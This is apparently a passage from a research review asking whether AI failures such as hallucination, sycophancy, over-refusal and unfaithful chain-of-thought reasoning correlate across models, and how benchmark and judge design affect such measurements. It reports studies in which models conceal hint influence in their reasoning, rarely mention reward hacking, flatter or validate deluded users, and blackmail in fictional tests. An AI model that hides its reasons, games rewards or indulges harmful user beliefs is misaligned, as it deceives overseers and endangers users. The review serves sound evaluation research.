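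Such ceilings are common in safety tests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the prompts in one widely used set. They fitted a separate single-trait model to each of six benchmarks, reasoning that the benchmarks concern different harms rather than one underlying competence. This view is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, since refusals can form one dimension within a test even if different safety tests have little in common.

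The share of variance a factor explains also depends on the number of answers per prompt. Zhang and colleagues simulated models whose refusals depended on a single trait. The first component explained only 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, because so many individual answers were due to chance, but 73% with ten. A low percentage in an analysis of single answers therefore doesn't count against a general factor, and the percentages from these studies are not directly comparable.

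### Effects of a shared judge

Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation in Petrova and Burden's main analysis, which could have created some of the general factor. This would happen if the judge gave some models more favourable scores on every behaviour because of their general style. Equal generosity to all models would have no such effect, because adding a constant to every score does not change correlations. If the style effect accounted for 20% of the variance in every score, behaviours that are otherwise unrelated would correlate at 0.2, and the first component of 37 such behaviours would explain about 22% of the variance. To produce the observed average correlation of 0.54 by itself, the style effect would have to account for more than half the variance.

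Petrova and Burden's checks make that unlikely. On 50 conversations, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters. On about 450 conversations, they correlated at 0.77 with GPT-5.2's scores and 0.72 with Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but the other two judges also rated them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points, so it doesn't seem to favour other Claude models.

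These checks leave two gaps. First, they don't show whether the judge can tell the behaviours apart. When human raters and the judge marked which specific faults a model had shown, they hardly agreed, with an overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge's scores reflect an overall impression more than the particular fault being tested, the behaviours will look more alike than they are.

The other gap is that comparing AI judges with each other cannot reveal a preference they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three AI judges rated answers from the same 25 models. Averaged over five traits, the correlation between the people's ratings and the judges' was 0.51. The AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's. The models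 also described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), these descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the people's. AI models may therefore share some idea of a good answer that people do not, although with 25 models the difference is barely significant.

A factor can also be reproducible without describing behaviour. Models' answers to Contreras's questionnaire formed five factors that reappeared when the analysis used different runs or left out one developer's models, but a model's scores on those factors had an average correlation of only 0.09 with how people rated its actual answers.

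Human judges would not necessarily solve the problem. People let an overall impression colour their ratings of separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found no credible evidence that the effect is stronger in AI judges than in trained human markers. The estimated size of the effect depended heavily on the statistical method, though. The same human markers' halo scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

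Using different scoring methods for different tests can create extra factors. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, language models judged all four benchmarks on the refusal factor and none of the others. The two benchmarks on the contextual harm factor are the only ones scored by text matching. One of them, AdvBench, consists of ordinary harmful requests, so one would expect it to be grouped with HarmBench. The scoring method may explain why it was grouped with a health benchmark instead. Gringras found that replacing an AI judge with a simple keyword rule for detecting refusals would have changed four out of five findings and reversed some of them.

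The choice of judge affects measurements of some failures more than others. When Hasan and Biswas compared two AI judges, the correlation between their scores was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance, where they disagreed mostly on borderline answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges tend to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark wrong answers as right when they would make the same mistake. This would tend to hide differences in factual accuracy between models, and so weaken the correlations between accuracy and other failures.

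### Models from the same developer

Models from one developer often behave alike. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, measured this in 18 models from six developers with a fill-in-the-blank test. Each item was a short passage with a missing phrase and five options, rated in advance on a scale from 1 to 5 so that no judge had to score the answers.

On 14 of the scales, one end represents a clear fault, such as giving in to an authority figure or treating a settled question as open. For each of these scales, Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers that had complete data. Agreement among the rankings was 0.527 on a statistic that is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated, which is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.49 between scales. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest level of the fault on 13 of the 14,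 and Meta had the highest on 10.

Five of the 14 scales measure kinds of sycophancy and two measure false balance, so some agreement is expected. But the statistic hardly changes, at about 0.50, when each of these groups is merged into one scale, leaving nine scales. It was much lower (0.289, indistinguishable from chance) on three scales that measure political or social leanings and have no right answer. Developers therefore seem to differ consistently in how well their models avoid recognised faults, as one would expect if some simply put more work into avoiding them. The exception most relevant to hallucination is overconfidence, on which the five developers' averages were nearly the same (1.85 to 1.98).

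However, models from the same developer differed from each other about as much as the developers' averages did. Meta ranked poorly in large part because of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, Meta would have moved from last to third on two of the scales. On false balance, the larger Llama 3.3 70B did better than every Claude model.

Differences between developers are clearer in Petrova and Burden's results. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five models, and Mistral made the bottom three. Six developers have at least three models in the sample, 21 in total. Among these models, differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the published overall scores, compared with an expected 25% if developers made no difference. (This calculation is not Petrova and Burden's.) Capability explains some of this, since the developers with the best-behaved models also make some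 of the most capable ones. But in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, capability did not account for all the differences between developers. Even the more capable models scored anywhere from 0.01 to 1.00 on avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

The 24 models therefore count as fewer than 24 independent observations. Models from different developers may not be fully independent either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Even so, chance cannot explain the general factor. With only nine independent cases, one per developer, the first component of random data would rarely explain more than about 30% of the variance, half of what Petrova and Burden found.

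The similarity within developers does change how the factor should be interpreted. Petrova and Burden suggest that because the behaviours go together, training a model to improve on one may improve the others. They also acknowledge that the factor could arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviours, in which case improving one need not improve the others. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and see whether the behaviours still correlate. If Anthropic's more sycophantic models were also its worst reward hackers, and the same held at OpenAI and Google, differences in overall effort between developers could not explain the pattern. Petrova and Burden have published the scores needed for this test, but with three or four models per developer, the result would be very imprecise.

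## Whether tests of the same failure agree with one another

A correlation between hallucination scores and sycophancy scores means little if two tests of sycophancy rank the same models differently. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that two benchmarks give opposite results for Google's Gemini. *SycEval*, which checks whether a model changes its answer when the user objects, ranks Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested. ELEPHANT, which looks for excessive validation in personal advice, ranks it the least sycophantic.

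The contradiction is less serious than it sounds, because *SycEval* compared only three models, whose sycophancy rates ranged from 56.71% to 62.47%, and the two benchmarks may have used different versions of Gemini. Still, correlating hallucination with one of these benchmarks could easily give a different result from correlating it with the other.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check tests against one another, which is to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Tests have convergent validity if different methods of measuring the same trait agree. They have discriminant validity if measures of different traits agree less than that. Here is an invented example with two failures and two methods:

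| | Hallucination, multiple choice | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Hallucination, AI judge | Sycophancy, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, multiple choice | (0.8) | | | |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | 0.4 | (0.8) | | |
| Hallucination, AI judge | 0.6 | 0.2 | (0.8) | |
| Sycophancy, AI judge | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.8) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlation a test would have with a second version of itself that used new questions. The two values of 0.6 are the convergent correlations, between different methods of measuring the same failure. Campbell and Fiske wanted these to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different failures, whether measured by different methods (0.2) or by the same method (0.4). The table meets all three conditions. If the 0.4s were 0.7s, a model's rank would depend more on the format of the test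 than on the failure.

In practice, different measures of the same trait sometimes agree well. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compared three ways of measuring six personality facets, such as respectfulness, in simulated users. Correlations between different measures of the same facet (convergent correlations) averaged 0.73, and 68% of 360 comparisons met all three conditions.

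### Benchmarks with the same label

Few AI benchmarks fit into such a table, because nobody designed them to vary one thing at a time. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ran 53 models on 56 existing benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its creators said it measured. It then dropped four benchmarks because the best models hardly differed from the median one, and four more because their scores depended on formatting. One of the second four had a prompt requiring one-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

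Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but they agreed about as well with capability benchmarks under other labels. Safety benchmarks that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" (recognising harmful content) or "bias" often had correlations with one another that were close to zero or negative.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because one label can cover tests that measure different things. The tests labeled "bias" include Discrim-Eval, which rewards a model for treating groups equally, and a test of whether a model treats groups differently when it should, for example in questions about affirmative action. A model that always ignores group membership would do well on the first and badly on the second.

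The researchers also analysed individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the models' results and predicted them twice, once by giving each model a single trait for both benchmarks and once by giving it a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Among pairs with the same label, separate traits improved accuracy by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both gains look small partly because a question's difficulty is already a strong predictor of the result, so comparing the gains is more informative than looking at their size.

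Separate traits gave the largest gain, 0.062, for pairs of one refusal test and one over-refusal test. In the single-trait model, a higher trait value raises scores on both tests, so the model cannot represent a trade-off between them. A single tendency towards caution could therefore also produce this gain. Over-refusal tests agreed well with one another, and separate traits gave a gain of only 0.010.

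A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. The usual accuracy score for BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. When the correct answer is "unknown", a model can miss it because it reasons poorly or because it relies on a stereotype. Companies that release models often report the BBQ accuracy score as their only measure of bias.

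### Exchanging prompts and scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of a benchmark's prompts from the effect of its scoring. They took five benchmarks of harmful compliance, each with its own prompts, AI judge and scoring rubric. They collected 13 open models' answers to all the prompts, then had every judge score every answer.

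ForbiddenQuestions' own judge marked 97% of the answers to the benchmark's prompts unsafe. The JailbreakBench judge, which looks for specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ranking of models also changed. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places. For eight of the 13 models, changing the judge altered the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did.

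Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared rankings for each kind of harm:

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
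| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

A category meets their criterion if the first figure exceeds the second. The first four categories do, but by at most 0.029, which is negligible with 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the analysis exploratory.

The first column is more useful on its own. For the first seven harms, the benchmarks agree fairly well about which models are safer. The harms are hard to distinguish because a model that refuses one tends to refuse the others, as Zhang and colleagues also found. Three of the 13 models had been edited to stop them refusing, which widens the range of scores and raises all these correlations. For hate, political campaigning and privacy, the benchmarks disagree about the harm itself. A model asked how data breaches expose private information might give a general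 explanation, which some judges penalise and others accept unless it includes usable steps. The researchers also matched categories by name, so "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may be about different things.

### Several behaviours within HarmBench

A single benchmark can also mix several behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HarmBench as scored on the HELM Safety leaderboard, with results for 81 models on 398 prompts. The prompts consist of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

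The score seems to measure more than a tendency to refuse harmful requests, because giving each language model a single trait predicted the results less well than giving it a separate trait for each type of prompt. On hidden results, the best single-trait statistical model had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the one with separate traits (lower is better). The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603.

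Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that memorised less could then score better on HarmBench without being more inclined to refuse. When they removed the copyright prompts, a second trait still helped, but only a little (0.278 against 0.293). Most of HarmBench may therefore measure something close to a single tendency, which would fit its high correlation with SORRY-Bench in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

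Mixing behaviours can also create misleading differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse, the two groups still differed significantly on 13 prompts. When they matched the models separately for each type of prompt, only one difference remained. But this matching can hide real differences between the developers, so it doesn't prove that the 13 differences were spurious.

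### How unreliable tests weaken a correlation

Random error in two tests makes the correlation between them smaller than the correlation between the things they measure. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose hallucination and sycophancy truly correlate at 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.33. If each test had four times as many questions of the same quality, the reliabilities would rise to 0.80 and 0.86, and the observed correlation would rise to about 0.50.

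Random error cannot explain all the disagreement between safety benchmarks. Two tests of the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.5, would still correlate at 0.5. In a sample of 53 models, chance can easily move a correlation by about 0.2, but clearly negative correlations need another explanation.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to correct an observed correlation for unreliable measurement. Contreras did this after finding that models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves had an average correlation, across five traits, of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. The questionnaire had 300 items, and each of the 25 models answered it 30 times. The people's ratings were not very reliable (0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait), so even a perfect questionnaire would have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78. After correction, four of the five correlations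 were still between −0.18 and 0.26. The correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but the uncorrected figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70.

The models' descriptions of themselves most clearly failed to match people's ratings on guardedness, a trait that includes refusing ambiguous requests. People's ratings were more reliable for this trait than for any other, yet their correlation with the self-descriptions was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

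The questionnaire had an internal consistency of at least 0.93 on every trait, but its two types of item failed a test of convergent validity. Some items asked models how far they agreed with a statement, and others asked what they would do in a scenario. For the same kinds of behaviour, the two types produced unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of −0.067.

### How a shared method strengthens a correlation

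Using the same format or judge to test two failures raises the correlation between their scores, whereas random error lowers it. In the invented table at the start of this section, 60% of the variance in every score comes from the failure, 20% from the method and 20% from chance, and the true correlation between the two failures is 1/3. Tests of the two failures therefore correlate at 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 when they use different methods and at 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 when they share one.

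Correcting for reliability can make this worse. A researcher who used one AI judge for both failures would observe a correlation of 0.4, divide it by the reliability of 0.8, and report a true correlation of 0.5. The correction removes random error but still treats the judge's consistent preferences as part of the failures. With all four tests, the researcher could instead take the correlation between different failures measured by different methods, 0.2, and divide it by the convergent correlation, 0.6. The result, 1/3, is correct as long as the two methods' own effects are unrelated to each other and to the failures.

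Gringras changed test items from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, with a matching change in scoring, and measured safety rose by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and 19.6 points on a sycophancy test. Changes in how a test is given can also affect models very differently, which is what alters correlations. Gringras also tried software that splits a question among several copies of a model, most of which don't see the answer options. On the same sycophancy items, Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 became 18.8 points less so.

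*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also found signs of a method effect, meaning that scores depend partly on how a benchmark tests for bias. One benchmark's scores for gender bias and racial bias agreed more than two different benchmarks' scores for gender bias. Models that stereotype by gender may also stereotype by race, but that alone would not explain why the two measures of gender bias agreed less.

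In a regression from the same paper on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an AI judge format strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.526), while sharing a concept did not (−0.058). This is weaker evidence than the coefficients suggest, because AI judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the regression could barely separate the effect of AI judges from the effect of measuring refusal. The one multiple-choice refusal test did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests, which supports the paper's interpretation but is only a single case.

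### Poor tests, or several failures under one name

Two tests of the same failure may disagree because at least one of them is bad, or because the failure is several different failures grouped under one name. If they score the same answers differently, the problem is in the measurement. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that automatic methods for detecting hallucinations correlate weakly with one another or not at all. On some data, one method labelled nearly everything a hallucination, which can be explained without assuming that there are several kinds of hallucination.

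Tests may also disagree because they measure different failures. *HalluLens* (2025) argues that TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy instead of hallucination, since many of the errors it catches are human misconceptions that models learned from their training data. Such errors could have different causes from invented facts. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the rank correlation between TruthfulQA and a new hallucination test was 0.289, which was not statistically significant.

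The case that sycophancy is several different failures is stronger. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied in them by whether the model responds to the user's opinions or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four papers covered models that openly give in to a user's factual error. Only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work.

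They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while subtle behaviours directed at the user as a person averaged only 0.14. A single researcher's ratings had a reliability of 0.184. Averaging 106 such ratings is enough to raise the reliability to 0.960, so the higher figure is not a sign of consensus.

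Models' test scores are more relevant to whether sycophantic behaviours share a cause than researchers' disagreement about the word "sycophancy", since one mechanism could produce all of the behaviours. Syco-bench measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions. The four scores are only weakly related across models. The benchmark's creator suggests that the tests may capture separate aspects of sycophancy or that some of them may be poor. If each test reproduced its own ranking of models with new questions, random error could not explain the weak correlations, and the tests would be more likely to be measuring separate behaviours. Experiments on models' internal activity also distinguish sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise.

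Measures that agree little with one another can still be useful when combined. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs that need not correlate, and it would be less useful if it left out the ones that didn't correlate with the rest. A total score for bias or sycophancy could be useful in the same way. But its correlation with hallucination would depend on the mix of behaviours it covered, and could change if the benchmark's creators added more questions about praise and fewer about factual errors.

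## Failures that occur together in a single answer

Correlations across models don't show whether two failures occur in the same answers. A model could flatter users in some conversations and misreport its reasoning in others. Testing whether sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning occur together would require comparing how often a single model's reasoning is unfaithful when it gives way to the user and when it doesn't. The standard test of faithful reasoning doesn't allow this comparison because it examines only answers in which the model gave way. Researchers therefore have to compare different kinds of influence or look for signs of sycophancy in the reasoning itself.

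### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me*, they put misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the cues. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration of the problem in modern language models.

*Lie to Me* applied the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, using six hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. For each influenced answer, meaning one that switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint:

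faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A 2025 Anthropic study found much lower rates, which *Lie to Me* gives as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The newer figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, but the newer hints were more explicit and the judging criteria differed, so the increase is not good evidence of improvement. The Anthropic study also linked unfaithful reasoning to reward hacking. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

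Whether sycophancy occurs together with unfaithful reasoning depends on what counts as acknowledging an influence on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared Claude's judgements of 10,276 influenced answers with those of a second method, which searched for phrases such as "professor suggested" and sent answers without a match to a panel of three other models.

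| Hint | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag gives this option as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 88.4% | 79.4% |

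Claude judges models to be less open about deferring to a professor than about using a stolen answer key, which suggests that sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning go together. But by the other method, models acknowledge deferring to the professor more often than any other influence.

Most of the disagreement concerns reasoning that mentions the professor's suggestion and then presents an analysis that "also" arrives at it. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while Claude usually doesn't, because the suggestion is presented as incidental. Claude's standard is closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness, since the tested model had chosen a different option before it saw the hint, but Young regards both readings as defensible and had no human labels to compare them with. On the professor hints, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases, when about 54% would be expected by chance.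 They also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

Models that followed hints more often were not clearly less likely to acknowledge doing so. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the number of influenced answers and the faithfulness rate, as judged by Claude, is about 0.29, calculated from the published figures. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.34 to 0.74.

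The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on where researchers look. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. The paper suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt only asked them to select one option, so many final answers may have left it out because they were short.

### Other tests of faithful reasoning

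The hint test checks whether the reasoning discloses an influence, while other tests check whether the reasoning affects the answer at all. One replaces the reasoning with three dots, and another trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps. In both, a changed answer counts as evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In three small models, the hint test had classed at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint as unfaithful. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed more than 20% of these answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Making Llama-3.2-3B forget a reasoning step changed at least half of its testable answers on every task and with every hint. Gemma 3 4B did better on the first test and worse on the second, so which models appear faithful depends on the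 test used.

But an answer can pass one of these tests and fail the hint test without contradiction. A hint may lead a model to write a biased argument, which may then lead it to the hinted option. The paper reports evidence of this. When the model was given reasoning written in response to a professor's hint, but not the hint itself, it became more likely to choose the hinted option, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning was therefore a cause of the answer, but someone reading it to detect sycophancy would have missed the professor's influence.

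The paper also argues that many omissions are due to brevity, because models often mention the hint if they get enough attempts. With 16 attempts, Gemma's chance of mentioning the professor at least once was close to 90%. But Gemma could reach that figure while leaving the professor out of most attempts. If the chance were the same on every attempt and every question, 13% per attempt would be enough, since 1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89. The paper's AI judge was also poor at recognising acknowledgements, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although the results from the other two tests held up when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

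Training experiments give another reason to treat these measures separately. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains models to do well on one measure of faithfulness and evaluates them on the others. A thesis that includes this work, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports that improvements do not consistently transfer and concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), by contrast, three measures correlated at 0.67 or more across individual answers. But two of them are the change in a probability and the change in its logarithm, so a strong correlation between those two is expected.

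Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when there is no hint to follow. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning for each answer (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. Nobody had suggested an answer in these cases, so sycophancy cannot be the only source of unfaithful reasoning.

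### Sycophancy in the reasoning

In realistic use, a model may learn the user's opinion from an email or a profile. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. They measured how often the answer matched the user's preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it:

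unrecorded adoption = share of answers that match the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Unrecorded adoption was 0.03 to 0.21 higher with the tool, depending on the model. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Hint tests that put the cue in the user's message may therefore underestimate how often sycophancy goes unrecorded when models work as agents.

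Some of these answers may not have been sycophantic. Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference. The cues favoured each side equally often, so a model that ignored them but always took a side would match the preference about half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model did not commit to a position without the cue. A model might still take a side on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the cue, and it would then have no decision to follow the cue to record.

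Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, looked for sycophancy directly in models' reasoning. They asked five models that process both images and text about clock faces, medical images, mathematical figures and pictures used to test for stereotypes. For each question a model answered correctly, they then had a user assert a wrong answer. AI judges labelled the reasoning and the final answer separately as sycophantic or not. The two labels nearly always matched, with an average gap of 1.39 percentage points when the user's claim came with the question and 0.77 when it came after the model's first answer.

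Islam and colleagues call a model faithful when the labels for its reasoning and answer match, but such a model could still fail the hint test. Suppose a user wrongly says that a clock shows 4:00, and the model writes that, on a closer look, the hour hand points to four. The reasoning and the answer are both sycophantic, so the labels match, but the reasoning doesn't mention the user and contains a false observation. This seems to be common on the clock questions, where sycophancy most often first appeared in the model's description of the image. The judges were less reliable at locating where sycophancy began than at detecting it.

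Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. They compared six older models' answers with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic, although it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more so. In some cases where the models were still sycophantic, they justified the suggested answer with contradictions, miscalculations or invented facts. Islam and colleagues would label both the reasoning and the answer in such a case as sycophantic, so the two studies are compatible.

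Hallucination and sycophancy also appear in the same answer in these cases, partly because of how the tests are designed. When the suggested answer is wrong, any argument that reaches it has to contain a mistake. If sycophantic answers contained more invented facts than equally wrong answers given without a suggestion, that would be evidence of a closer link.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the models' reasoning caused their sycophantic answers. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure tested, replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written earlier, and left the user's claim in place. On the mathematics questions, 79.2% of the answers became correct again, compared with 31.4% on the medical questions. The restored reasoning may have stated the correct answer, so some of the corrected answers could have been copied from it.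 But most of the medical answers were still wrong, so correct written reasoning does not guarantee an answer that follows from it.

### Giving way when the first answer was wrong

Models give way more often on questions they had already answered incorrectly. Feng and colleagues first asked each question neutrally, then added a suggestion that was wrong and different from the model's first answer. The table averages their results over the six models:

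| Suggestion and format | Gave way, first answer right | Gave way, first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User, direct answer | 26% | 45% |
| Professor, direct answer | 50% | 61% |
| User, with reasoning | 15% | 27% |
| Professor, with reasoning | 24% | 36% |

The rate was higher after a wrong first answer in 23 of the 24 comparisons for individual models. The exception was GPT-3.5 with reasoning and a professor's suggestion.

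Feng and colleagues suggest that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. Unstable guesses could also explain part of the difference. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess again whenever the prompt changes, and on a question with four options a fresh guess would match the suggestion 25% of the time, close to the 27% in the third row. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant sentence would show how many answers change even without a suggestion.

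Sycophancy is more common under the conditions that produce hallucination, which could make the two correlate without any other link. Suppose half of a model's questions are hard and half are easy. The model invents facts in 40% of its answers to hard questions and 5% of its answers to easy ones. It gives way to the user in 45% of its answers to hard questions and 26% of its answers to easy ones. Suppose also that the two failures are independent within each group. Over all the questions, 27% of the answers that give way contain invented facts, compared with 20% of the others. A study of whether the failures share a mechanism therefore has to compare answers to questions that are equally hard for the model.

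### A correlation that changes sign with context

Whether sycophancy occurs alongside other failures can also depend on what the user believes. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in conversations where an AI model played users in growing distress. The conversations were matched, with and without a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious. When one simulated user said they had skipped lunch because they were too busy texting the chatbot, OLMo-3-7B replied that a good chat can be the best nourishment.

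For the most dangerous part of each conversation, the researchers counted how many replies in a row had shown a given kind of sycophancy. They then correlated the length of each run with whether the next reply directed the user to professional or social support. A positive correlation therefore means that the next reply tended to be safer after a longer run.

| Kind of sycophancy | Distress only | Distress and delusion |
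|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's premise | 0.26 | −0.44 |
| Validating the user's emotions | about −0.33 | about −0.33 |
| Hedging instead of giving clear guidance | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The sign in the first row plausibly changes because the model is accepting different kinds of premises. A distressed user often believes they are in trouble, and a model that accepts this has good reason to suggest help. A deluded user may believe that self-harm has a spiritual purpose, and a model that accepts this has less reason to intervene. After at least four replies in a row that accepted the user's premise, chatbots suggested support 60% of the time in conversations without a delusion and 24% of the time in those with one. A study that mixed the two kinds of conversation could find a correlation near zero and wrongly conclude that accepting premises is unrelated to safety.

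Aquilina and colleagues propose that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to intervene later, but their correlations pool replies from all six chatbots. In the conversations with delusions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 rarely confirmed the user's beliefs and almost always suggested support when the danger was greatest. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B often confirmed the beliefs and suggested support in only 12% and 6% of the most dangerous turns. These differences could produce much of the −0.44 correlation even if run length had no effect within any single chatbot. Calculating the correlation separately for each chatbot would test the proposal more directly.

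## Experiments that train in one failure and measure the others

Researchers can train a failure into a model and see what else changes. The original and the altered copy share their pretraining, their developer and most of their abilities, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Differences in these factors could always explain a correlation across released models.

The comparison still needs a control, because any further training can disturb a model's behaviour. The usual control is another copy that gets the same amount of training on harmless data:

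effect on B of training in A = change in B after training in A − change in B after the control training

If training on insecure code made a model 12 points more sycophantic, and the same amount of training on secure code made it 9 points more sycophantic, the security flaws would account for only 3 of the 12 points.

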